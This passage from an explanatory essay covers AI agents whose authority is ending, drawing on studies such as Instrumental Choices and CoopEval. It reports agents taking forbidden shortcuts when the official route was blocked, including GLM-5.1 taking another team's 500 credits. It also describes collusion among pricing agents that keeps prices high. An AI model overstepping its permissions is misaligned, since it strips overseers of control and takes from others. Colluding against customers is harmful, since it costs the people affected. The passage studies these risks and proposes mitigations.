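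Approvals take up people's time, and tired approvers may grant requests without checking them carefully. Limits that stop the agent from finishing its job can also provoke the conduct they are meant to prevent. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official route was open and 37 of 210 when it was blocked, a rise of 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference. Most of those that took the shortcut did so after the official route had failed.

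Models differed in what they did when the official way to complete a task was blocked. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Agents need an acceptable way to stop. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Either a reminder of the policy or an official way to report being blocked reduced this to 4 of 18. Many of the remaining cases were transfers from other teams' budgets, which the software still allowed. An owner who tightens limits near expiry should therefore tell the agent that unfinished work is acceptable, and remove forbidden options from its tools where possible.

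### Binding contracts between agents

An agent near its end might also stop cooperating with other agents. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to prevent this, using six models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told the models to maximise their own points. In a single round, which resembles a last round because no more rounds follow, the models achieved only 7% of the possible gain from cooperating. The table compares this result with those under several arrangements meant to support cooperation.

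| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Single round, no arrangement | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of their past conduct | 23% to 32% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner and no known end | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for agents who delegate to it | 70% |
| Binding contracts | 80% |

Contracts can help on a known last day, when repetition can't, because they change what the agents earn in the round itself. In the experiment, each agent proposed payments for particular actions, and the agents then voted on the proposals.

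The two sales representatives from the earlier game could agree that anyone who defects while the other cooperates must pay the other 3 points. A lone defector would then keep 2 points instead of 5, which is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation. The cooperator would get 3 points instead of 0, which is more than the 1 point from mutual defection. Each would then do better by cooperating, whatever the other does, even in week 10.

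Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that scored best. With contracts or a mediator, the models then achieved almost the whole gain. Without any arrangement, switching pushed out the more cooperative models and made the results even worse. The simulation included weaker models such as GPT-4o, which handled contracts poorly. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from 2025, so current agents may do better or worse.

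Giving the models more detailed records of past conduct made them cooperate slightly less. This is discouraging, because a reputation that lasts beyond one job restrains many departing employees. Records also require a stable identity, and Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no registration system to provide one.

Contracts have a similar practical problem. In the games, the experimenters enforced every payment, but a real agent usually owns nothing, and once its authority has expired, its partner can pursue only the owner. The owners would have to guarantee the payments or place the money with a third party before the work starts. Real contracts also leave gaps, and because an agent on its last day has no future business to protect, how it acts in those gaps depends only on its own norms.

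Contracts may also sustain cooperation that harms other people. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among agents can become collusion, and Hadfield and Koh cite studies in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any contract. Two shop agents with a binding agreement not to undercut each other would keep it until their last day, even though their customers would benefit if they broke it.
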